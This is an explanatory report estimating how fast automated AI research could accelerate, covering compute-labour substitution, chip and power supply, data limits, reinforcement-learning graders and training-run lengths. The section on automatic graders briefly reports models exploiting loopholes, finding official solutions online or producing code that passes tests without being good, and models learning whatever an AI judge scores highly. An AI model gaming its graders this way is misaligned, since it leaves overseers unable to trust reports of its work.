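research output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*C* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, both measured relative to their starting amounts. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

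research output = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L)

If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5 = 2, so extra labour can at most double output. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the two inputs multiply, as in the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, where output rises with L^0.55. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises output 12.6-fold.

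| Increase in labour, with the same compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 (L^0.55) | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 12.6 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.0 | 158 | 2,550 |

Doubling labour has nearly the same effect in every column. So the modest help AI gave researchers until recently is weak evidence of what millions of automated researchers could do.

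In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the elasticity affects the feedback loop. If it is above 1, progress on a fixed set of chips accelerates without limit whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If it is exactly 1, the same acceleration requires r multiplied by labour's weight to be above 1. The r of 1.39 in the 17-month example is too low with a weight of 0.55, since 1.39 × 0.55 = 0.76. If the elasticity is below 1, the acceleration eventually fades unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, in which case human researchers alone could have set off the acceleration.

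### Two opposite estimates from the same data

To measure the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price of computing power halves and a company then uses twice as much of it per employee, the elasticity is 1. If the company uses four times as much, the elasticity is 2. They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, and wages came from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites.

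Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make it easy to replace compute with labour. In their other model, they assume that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so they count how many such experiments a company can run. This gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

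The results differ because the price of a calculation fell steeply while the largest models grew even faster, so the price of each near-full-size experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. Under the basic model, this means they bought more compute as it became cheaper, while under the other, it means they kept buying increasingly expensive experiments because staff could not replace them.

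Neither figure is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, the basic estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-full-size experiments a company could run is therefore constant in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second model's equation, so that model's close fit to the data means little.

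Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, so the assumed ratio may be far off. The results would still hold if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but if that factor changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

Automated researchers may also plan each test more carefully than the people in this data did, or learn more from small tests. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest models were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change whether progress accelerates without limit. But if AI kept getting better at learning from small tests, the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

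Anthropic's recent progress is weak evidence against the tightest limit. If software used to contribute half of overall progress, doubling the speed of software progress would make overall progress (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast, but its range extends below 1.5, and the company may also have given experiments more chips, as Tadepalli argues.

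An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable assumption for a fast scenario. The estimator should state that the result depends on it and repeat the calculation with an elasticity of 0.5. If labour increases a hundredfold, overall progress speeds up 6.8-fold with an elasticity of 1 and 1.5-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Small-scale tests and published results for individual improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

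In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If researchers discover it and companies then scale training up to 10^25 FLOP, the measured gain is fourfold. But some of that gain came from the extra compute, which would not be available if software improved on a fixed set of chips. Estimates of r that count the whole gain as software progress are therefore too high.

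Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the error is probably small, because companies will probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In another of his invented examples, a company checks the size of the error. It trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains another model with the new algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the true gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

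The logarithm of 2.5 is 76% of the logarithm of 3.3, so the correction would lower an r of 1.39 to 1.06. Even a moderate error could therefore change the conclusion about whether progress accelerates. More frequent measurements would reduce the error, and Davidson calls on companies to publish the data. His defence applies better to companies' internal figures than to the published estimates of r, some of which rely on progress over many years.

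Good ideas are also harder to recognise in small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, discusses what this means for automated researchers with little compute for experiments. In Davidson's first example, a test at 10^20 FLOP uses a hundred-thousandth as much compute as one at 10^25, but it shows a gain of only 10%, which researchers might dismiss.

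Researchers could instead test the idea at several sizes. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, tests at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would show gains of 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8 times. These tests would reveal the trend with about a thousandth of the compute of the full-size test. This method would not work for an idea that has no effect below some size, and researchers would still need a few large runs to confirm that the trend continued.

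### How quickly the supply of chips can grow

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). More recent data suggest slower growth. The November issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

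Leading companies have expanded faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, or about fourfold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI kept growing fourfold a year while the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of the world's AI chips by about 2030, so its growth will have to slow before then.

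New hardware orders take a long time to add computing power. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Energy and AI* (2025) that getting a data centre running takes two to three years, and building a transmission line in advanced economies takes four to eight. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. A new chip factory usually takes at least two years to start production, and often longer. The processors then go through packaging, which joins them to their memory. Packaging plants are quicker to expand than chip factories, but they are also short of capacity.

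The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits on growth. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can now supply, and the agency expects developers will not build all of them. It projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI accounting for three quarters of the increase.

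This implies slower growth in compute than the recent trend. If other companies' chips use as much power as OpenAI's, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would use roughly 110 to 170 terawatt-hours if run constantly for a year. Adding AI's share of the IEA's projected increase, about 390 terawatt-hours, would raise this three- to five-fold by 2030. OpenAI's figures also suggest that computing per unit of power has improved by about a third a year. Together, these rates would let AI compute grow about 1.7- to 1.8-fold a year, well below 2.5-fold. The calculation is rough, and the IEA's projection is based on governments' stated policies, so electricity use could exceed it. But someone who assumes 2.5-fold growth until 2030 is assuming that the industry will get much more electricity than the agency expects.

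Limits on computing power are already visible at the largest data centres. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of posts from Epoch AI, includes a forecast that no data centre will have much more capacity than Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's AI company, until the second half of 2027. Epoch expects the largest sites to return to the earlier trend around the end of that year.

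For a minimum date before about 2029, an estimator can use 2.5-fold growth in total capacity as the main assumption and 3.3-fold as the fast case. Because new hardware takes so long to arrive, faster growth would probably have to come from using existing chips differently.

### What a crash programme could add

To move quickly, a government could pool chips that companies already own or rent. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX add up to the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 3.5 times what OpenAI had alone. The United States could go further and take over every AI chip in the country. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone there, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so this would give the project roughly five to seven times OpenAI's capacity.

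The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so pooling the five developers' chips would let the project reach a given size of run about nine months sooner. Taking over all American AI chips would let it do so 12 to 15 months sooner. Both estimates assume that the project could connect chips in many places and would stop serving customers, whose payments help fund the industry. The gain would come only once, because the project would then have to wait for new chips like everyone else.

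In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an American project spending a share of GDP comparable to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and about two years ahead of the trend. No such project had begun by December 2026, so that date is no longer realistic. Private companies have also raised their spending so much since the estimate that public money would add less. For a programme that starts in 2027, a two-year lead over the trend is an optimistic assumption, and one year is a more cautious one.

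Pooling chips would also speed up research. Under the formula Tadepalli used, 3.5 times as much experiment compute with the same labour would make software progress 3.5^0.45 = 1.8 times as fast. The benefit would be larger if labour were a poor substitute for experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5 and practically unlimited automated labour, research output is proportional to compute, so 3.5 times as many chips would make software progress 3.5 times as fast.

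## Checking whether data and real-world feedback would hold progress back

Extra chips help only if models have something useful to learn from. At first this was mostly human-written text, which is in limited supply. Developers now get much of their training signal from tasks that a computer can grade, but a lot of human work gives feedback that is slow, expensive or ambiguous.

### How much human text is left

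The best-known estimate of the supply is in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), where Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026. In 2024 they revised this to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Fortune (2024) attributes the revision partly to developers having learned to make better use of the text they had.

The revised calculation starts with the number of web pages in Google's index:

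250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the median estimate to 510 trillion tokens. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on, but training on it several times helps as much as having three to five times as much text. With middle values of 20% and 4, the useful stock is 510 × 0.2 × 4, or about 400 trillion tokens. The largest known training set in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, and training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in just under four years.

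A training run that used the whole stock of text efficiently would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could exhaust the stock a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's nearly 10^27 FLOP, they will pass 6 × 10^27 in late 2027 and 5 × 10^28 in early 2029. The text would last longer if developers used more of that compute for graded tasks, which need little human writing.

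Other human data would not delay the limit for long. Private messages and social media posts might add a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* suggests that images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more. If training sets keep growing at its estimate of the recent rate, 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold increase would last only 2.3 years. Epoch AI still expects enough data to continue scaling until 2030, because models can generate more.

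### How graded tasks produce new training data

Reinforcement learning on a checkable task works as follows:

1. Someone writes a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader, such as a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.
2. The model attempts the task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
3. The grader scores each attempt.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely.
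5. The developer repeats this with other tasks, and drops tasks that have become too easy.

Suppose that 4 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.06, so each success is 0.94 above average and each failure is 0.06 below it. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, there is no difference to learn from.

Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts (1 − 0.98^64). If its chance on each attempt is 0.1%, that figure is 6%. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so developers need a steady supply of harder tasks as models improve.

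The successful attempts are new data. They can be better than any human example, and producing them takes little human material. DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, probably needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers, from which it generated trillions of tokens of training attempts.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check an answer quickly and cheaply. Without a reliable check, training on a model's own output can make the model worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence that repeated rounds of this training make the output more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

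Automatic graders are imperfect even for code. A model may find the official solution online instead of solving the problem, for example, and closing such loopholes takes many revisions. Code can also pass the tests without being good. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark.

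### What training tasks cost

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to write. Using it can cost more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in arguing for expensive ones, but the arithmetic shows that a badly written task can waste more money than it cost to write.

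Training models to do office work also requires copies of websites and software for them to practise on. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At $2,000 each, that would pay for 500,000 tasks. That sum is small next to the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026, so leading companies could afford many more tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees found quality control harder than finding money or experts. Experts are also scarce in some fields. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the head of Trajectory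 Labs, which builds training environments, says his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems and that the supply of good ones is limited.

### Whether skills transfer to work that is hard to check

A shortage of graders for some kinds of work would hardly matter if practice on graded tasks made models better at everything. The public evidence is weak, but it suggests transfer is limited. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that practice on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. This fits METR's finding that models do worse on open-ended tasks.

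The steep rise on the Remote Labor Index shows that progress extends beyond mathematics and code. But it does not show how much of that progress came from transfer, because developers have also been buying training tasks that involve spreadsheets, slides and other office work. A developer could test for transfer by leaving one kind of work out of training and seeing whether the model still got better at it.

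Developers can also use an AI judge to score work against written criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to essays and business plans, but the model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, including bad work if the judge has poor taste.

### How long one trial takes

Slow feedback limits learning even when the grader is perfect. If an AI needs *N* trials, can run *P* of them at once, and each takes time *t*, then

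minimum time = (*N* / *P*) × *t*

The table applies this to an AI that needs 1,000 trials to learn a skill. The times per trial are round numbers chosen for illustration, and real trials vary widely in length.

| Trial | Time per trial | 1,000 trials, 50 at once | 1,000 trials, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code test | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 17 hours |
| Small model-training experiment | 1 day | 20 days | 2.7 years |
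| Biology experiment on growing cells | 2 weeks | 9 months | 38 years |

Running trials at the same time saves the most time where each trial is slow, but it requires more chips or laboratory space. Trials in the same batch also can't build on one another's results, so the AI may need more of them. Learning from fewer trials helps in every field. But even if the biologist needed 100 trials instead of 1,000, running them one after another would still take almost four years.

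Some trials are much longer than those in the table. A full-scale training run can take three months or more, so developers can do at most four in a row each year. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can try each new version. Finding out which medicines slow human ageing might take 60 years.

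An AI can reach human level without making such discoveries, however, because it only has to do the work as well as people do. It can also learn from many people at once. If 1,000 biologists recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 333 years of experience to study. Long trials in biology therefore limit how soon AI can produce new medicines more than how soon it can match a biologist.

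Four months of video recordings would show which experiments biologists chose, but not which ones proved valuable five years later. An AI would have to use older records to learn how to judge which experiments are worth doing, and many of these records leave out the failures.

### Davidson's case that data will not stop an acceleration

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Better software lets a model reach the same ability with less data, so this kind of progress doesn't require ever larger datasets. Researchers can also use the same data in many experiments.

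Davidson argues that a better learning algorithm would make up for the shortage of real-world data. Today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, according to a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition. Davidson expects automated researchers to close this gap. AI could then learn a job from roughly as much experience as a person needs, and companies could collect that much data within months.

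Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained models transfer badly. This is his reply to sceptics who doubt that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work in the real world. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Similarly, people do string theory using learning abilities that evolved for life on the savanna.

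He does expect two delays. Companies now improve their data largely with the help of human experts, such as the former investment bankers OpenAI reportedly paid to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself, which takes more thinking and compute. The second delay is that new techniques will lack the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that taught models the old ones, so AI might match people at today's methods and then fall behind them again on methods it has just invented.

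Davidson thinks that these delays would lengthen each stage by about the same proportion. If AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more to become superintelligent, the delays might stretch these stages to six months and one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. Doubling every step in the growth model's 17-month example would extend it to 34 months.

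This conclusion depends on the delay not growing from one stage to the next. In the 17-month example, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the acceleration would disappear if data problems added another 31% to the time at every doubling (0.76 × 1.31 ≈ 1). That could happen if new techniques kept accumulating faster than AI learned to master them. Davidson expects better learning methods to solve this problem permanently, but a reader commented on the newsletter that good research judgement may itself require learning quickly from few examples, since the research frontier keeps moving. If so, the acceleration could not start until someone had found those better methods.

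Davidson thinks data could significantly delay the automation of AI R&D, before the explosion begins. This is his most important concession for a minimum-time estimate. His reason is that there is plenty of data on people writing code but much less on people exercising good research judgement. If skills transfer badly, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of the research process.

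### AI that excels in tests but not in practice

Four months before Davidson's article, Reed argued that automated researchers confined to a data centre would mostly get better at tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed thinks more efficient learning would not help with most jobs because the necessary data does not exist. The internet is full of advice about negotiating or running a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing either. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). Programming is unusual because the code people post online is the work itself.

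Reed does not expect simulations to substitute for real-world feedback. An AI that has never had access to real customers can't tell whether its simulated customers behave like them. Some information, such as whether people will buy a new product, does not exist until someone offers them the product. He therefore expects AI companies to need years of deployment across the economy before they have systems that are superhuman at everything.

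Part of Reed's case has weakened since May. He pointed out that models could write convincing strategy advice for a board game without being able to play it well, but the newest models improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*. His point about the lack of feedback outside games still holds.

Reed's argument also applies much less to AI research than to other work. An AI company can watch its own staff, run real experiments and see whether the next model is better. Reed told Transformer that this would still not be quick, because research includes unwritten skills such as running huge computing clusters. Even if every employee at a chip manufacturer wore a camera, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and enough small delays to add several years. Davidson's limit of a doubling and Reed's several years are both judgements that aren't based on a measured rate of learning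 from such recordings.

Companies might also refuse to share their records. Davidson gives an example in which three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, so the third could demand $4, the amount its data would add. Each firm would therefore prefer to be the one holding out. Davidson thinks that AI companies could avoid this by training a separate model for each firm, and that competition would gradually weaken firms that refused.

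James Tillman, Davidson's colleague at Forethought, has a narrower doubt about one estimate of how efficient AI could eventually become. The estimate extends Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, far beyond today's models, and implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Even if the estimate is right, such a brain would save compute by using far more experience than any person gets, so it would be of little use for jobs where experience is scarce.

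### What to assume in a fast scenario

When calculating a conditional minimum for SAR, an estimator can assume that AI companies already have, or can quickly make, the data they need to automate their own research. The estimator should list this assumption as a condition, then repeat the calculation assuming that every step after automation takes twice as long.

TED-AI and LEAP's AGI also require skill in other occupations. A reasonable fast case is four months of recordings for each occupation, with all occupations recorded at the same time. Companies could start recording before anyone has found the better learning algorithm, so the four months might add nothing to the total time. A slower case that follows Reed would add several years. For AI that can do physical work, the slow case is more plausible, since a robot can't practise a thousand times faster than real time outside a simulation.

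### Signs that data is the limit

If data were holding progress back, scores on mathematics and code would keep rising while scores on open-ended work stalled. Models would hardly improve at a given kind of office work until developers bought training tasks for it, then improve soon afterward. Developers would gain little from using more compute on the tasks they already had, so they would bid up the price of good new ones and spend more on them relative to chips.

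*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a more direct test that would separate the gains from better data from those from better algorithms. Suppose that an old algorithm with old data needs 100 units of compute to reach a given level of ability, a new algorithm with the old data needs 50, and the new algorithm with new data needs 20. The new algorithm made training twice as efficient and the new data made it 2.5 times as efficient, so data accounts for 57% of the fivefold gain on a logarithmic scale. If the improvements in data came from human experts and then stopped, an r of 1.39 would fall to 0.60, and the feedback loop would fade.

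Developers could also invent a programming language, give each new model only the manual, and count how many practice problems it needs to become fluent. A steep fall in that number from one model to the next would support Davidson's view that AI can learn to master its own inventions. If the number barely changed, the estimator should assume that automated research will slow as it moves beyond methods people have written about.

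## Finding the steps that cannot be shortened

Even a company with enough chips and data has to wait for some steps of AI research to finish, and these waits matter more as the other steps speed up. Suppose a project consists of 90 days of coding and analysis, followed by a 10-day test that cannot be shortened. If AI makes the coding and analysis 100 times faster, they take 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9. The project is about nine times faster, and the test now accounts for 92% of its length.

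### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to scientific progress. If a share *f* of the work becomes *S* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

However large *S* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share of the work that speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
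|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making 99% of the work 10 times faster has the same effect as making 90% of it 100 times faster. So once AI is fast at most tasks, a company gains more by giving it another kind of task than by making it faster at the tasks it already does.

Amdahl's law holds only if every project needs every step in the same proportions. Researchers can often change those proportions, for example by doing a few extra hours of analysis to show that a test is unnecessary. Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law accounts for the share and the productivity, but treats the bottlenecks as being as strong as possible. It therefore underestimates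 the speed-up wherever people can reorganise the work.

### Tasks that people still do

Some steps are slow only because AI can't do them yet. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. For a tenfold speed-up, the share that people still do at their old pace must fall below 10%. The last tasks may be hard to automate. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

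A bottleneck of this kind matters less if it keeps shrinking. If people always do 10% of the work, the speed-up can never exceed 10. But if that share starts at 10% and halves every year, the limit rises to 20 after one year and 40 after two, so progress can keep accelerating even though some tasks always remain.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this race in an economic model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes researchers in the others more productive, as when better software helps people design chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of other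 research makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the conclusion as long as tasks are automated fast enough.

Nobody knows whether AI companies will meet the "fast enough" condition. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress. The six-year figure is also a poor guide to the minimum time for human-level AI. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, which is roughly what SAR means, and it runs until growth is infinite, long after AI would have met any of the other definitions.

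### How long the largest training runs take

Even after AI had taken over every research task, a company would still have to wait for training runs to finish. In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI studied 38 large language models that were among the five largest when published, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Emberson and Edelman expected this growth to stop around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

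They expected a limit because a company that starts a long run commits itself to the algorithms and chips of the starting date. If it waits, it can use better ones. For a fixed finishing date and budget, the useful computation in a run of length *L* is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

where *g* is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and of computing power per dollar. This is largest when *L* = 1/g. Algorithms were becoming 3 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective, so

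g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and 1/g = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This is an upper limit, and a company worried about its rivals may stop much earlier.

It is hard to tell from public information how long runs take now. If the trend had continued, a typical frontier run would last about seven and a half months by December 2026. In September, Chan and colleagues wrote that runs can take three months or more, but they were citing the 2025 analysis rather than a new measurement.

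Release dates are weak evidence of how long training runs take. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Mantell and Stewart report that no model has led for as long since. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Companies can release models this often by running several training projects at once or by repeatedly improving the same underlying model, even if a full run takes longer than ever.

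### Two, three or four generations

Suppose automated researchers need several generations of models to reach human-level AI, and each finished model helps design the next. The table adds up only the training time.

| Length of each run | Two generations | Three generations | Four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 7.5 months | 15 months | 22.5 months | 30 months |
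| 3 months at first, then half as long each time | 4.5 months | 5.3 months | 5.6 months |

If each training run takes three months, a scenario that needs four generations of models will take at least a year, even if the research between runs takes no time. If it needs only two generations, the minimum is six months. Nobody knows how many generations it would take, because that depends on how much each model improves on the last.

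The growth model's 17-month example leaves out training time. From the third doubling on, the best algorithms would more than double in efficiency during each three-month training run, so every new model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

### Ways to avoid the wait

A company can improve a model without replacing it through post-training enhancements, such as better tools or a little extra training. Some of these changes take effect within hours. Eth and Davidson add that researchers might find new ways to modify parts of an existing system, and that a serious training bottleneck would give companies a strong reason to look for them.

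In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that the quickest improvements alone could make an AI much more capable. An agent could repeatedly redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in a few seconds each time. But the model would stay the same, so the gains would probably run out soon. Eth and Davidson noted in March 2025 that the extra training after the main run was becoming longer and more important, although it was still much shorter than the main run.

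Shorter runs are a more general solution. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company with a two-month training run whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. It could use a factor of 3 to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. They see the length of a run as a compromise between the value of finishing early, the price of computing power and other considerations, and finishing early becomes much more valuable when progress is very fast.

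Emberson and Edelman's formula leads to the same conclusion. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while hardware kept its old pace, *g* would rise to 11.3 and the longest worthwhile run would last about one month. A company that trained for three months would end up with a worse model than if it had waited for better algorithms and trained for one month.

Companies can also overlap their training runs, which produces more frequent releases but doesn't shorten the time it takes for one finished model to help create another. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between two three-month runs and starts the second six weeks after the first. It can then finish a new model every six weeks, but each run has only half the chips, and the first model is only half trained when the second run starts, so it can contribute little to the second one's design. The company could get some help from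 a model earlier by using it as a researcher before it was finished, if it were already good enough.

Research can overlap with training. The current AI can look for the next set of improvements while the chips train its successor. Research and training then compete for compute, but neither has to wait for the other to finish.

### Whether retraining would stop an acceleration

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines these ideas in a rough analysis. It starts from an estimate that software has to double about five times after full automation before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

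If each new model requires a full training run, the company has to make both the research and the training twice as fast to double its pace. Five doublings of software make the AI good enough to do the research in half the time. A sixth lets the company train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Doubling the pace therefore takes six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

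The same extra doubling has a larger effect on faster scenarios. If software had to double only once before the pace of progress doubled, retraining would make it two doublings. In the 17-month example, retraining raises the number of doublings from 2.6 to 3.6, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. Training must also be ten times as fast by then, so a run that took three months has to finish in nine days.

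Forethought also built a simple simulation in which automation arrives suddenly and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Half the compute goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table shows how long software efficiency takes to become infinite in the simulation. In reality, progress would reach some limit before then.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
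|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining triples the time if the first run took 100 days, but adds only 20% if companies have gradually shortened their runs as progress sped up before full automation. In the simulation with 100-day runs, companies have not started shortening them when automation arrives.

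Forethought concludes that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it, and that an acceleration lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or improvements without retraining turn out to be large. This conclusion assumes that developers can divide the training efficiently among the chips, whatever the length of the run. If a run contains a fixed sequence of steps that better algorithms cannot shorten, the delay from retraining could be much longer.

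### How the delay between rounds shapes growth

Ord defines the generation time as the time for one trip round the feedback loop, from one AI to the improved AI it helps to build. He examines what happens if this time has a minimum. If it is never less than one month, at most 12 generations fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the year's total is finite, however large the gains are. Growth can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date.

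They can fit if each generation takes half as long as the last. If the first takes three months, the total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

Economists' equations for an intelligence explosion usually treat improvement as continuous and so include no generation time, which is why they easily produce infinite growth.

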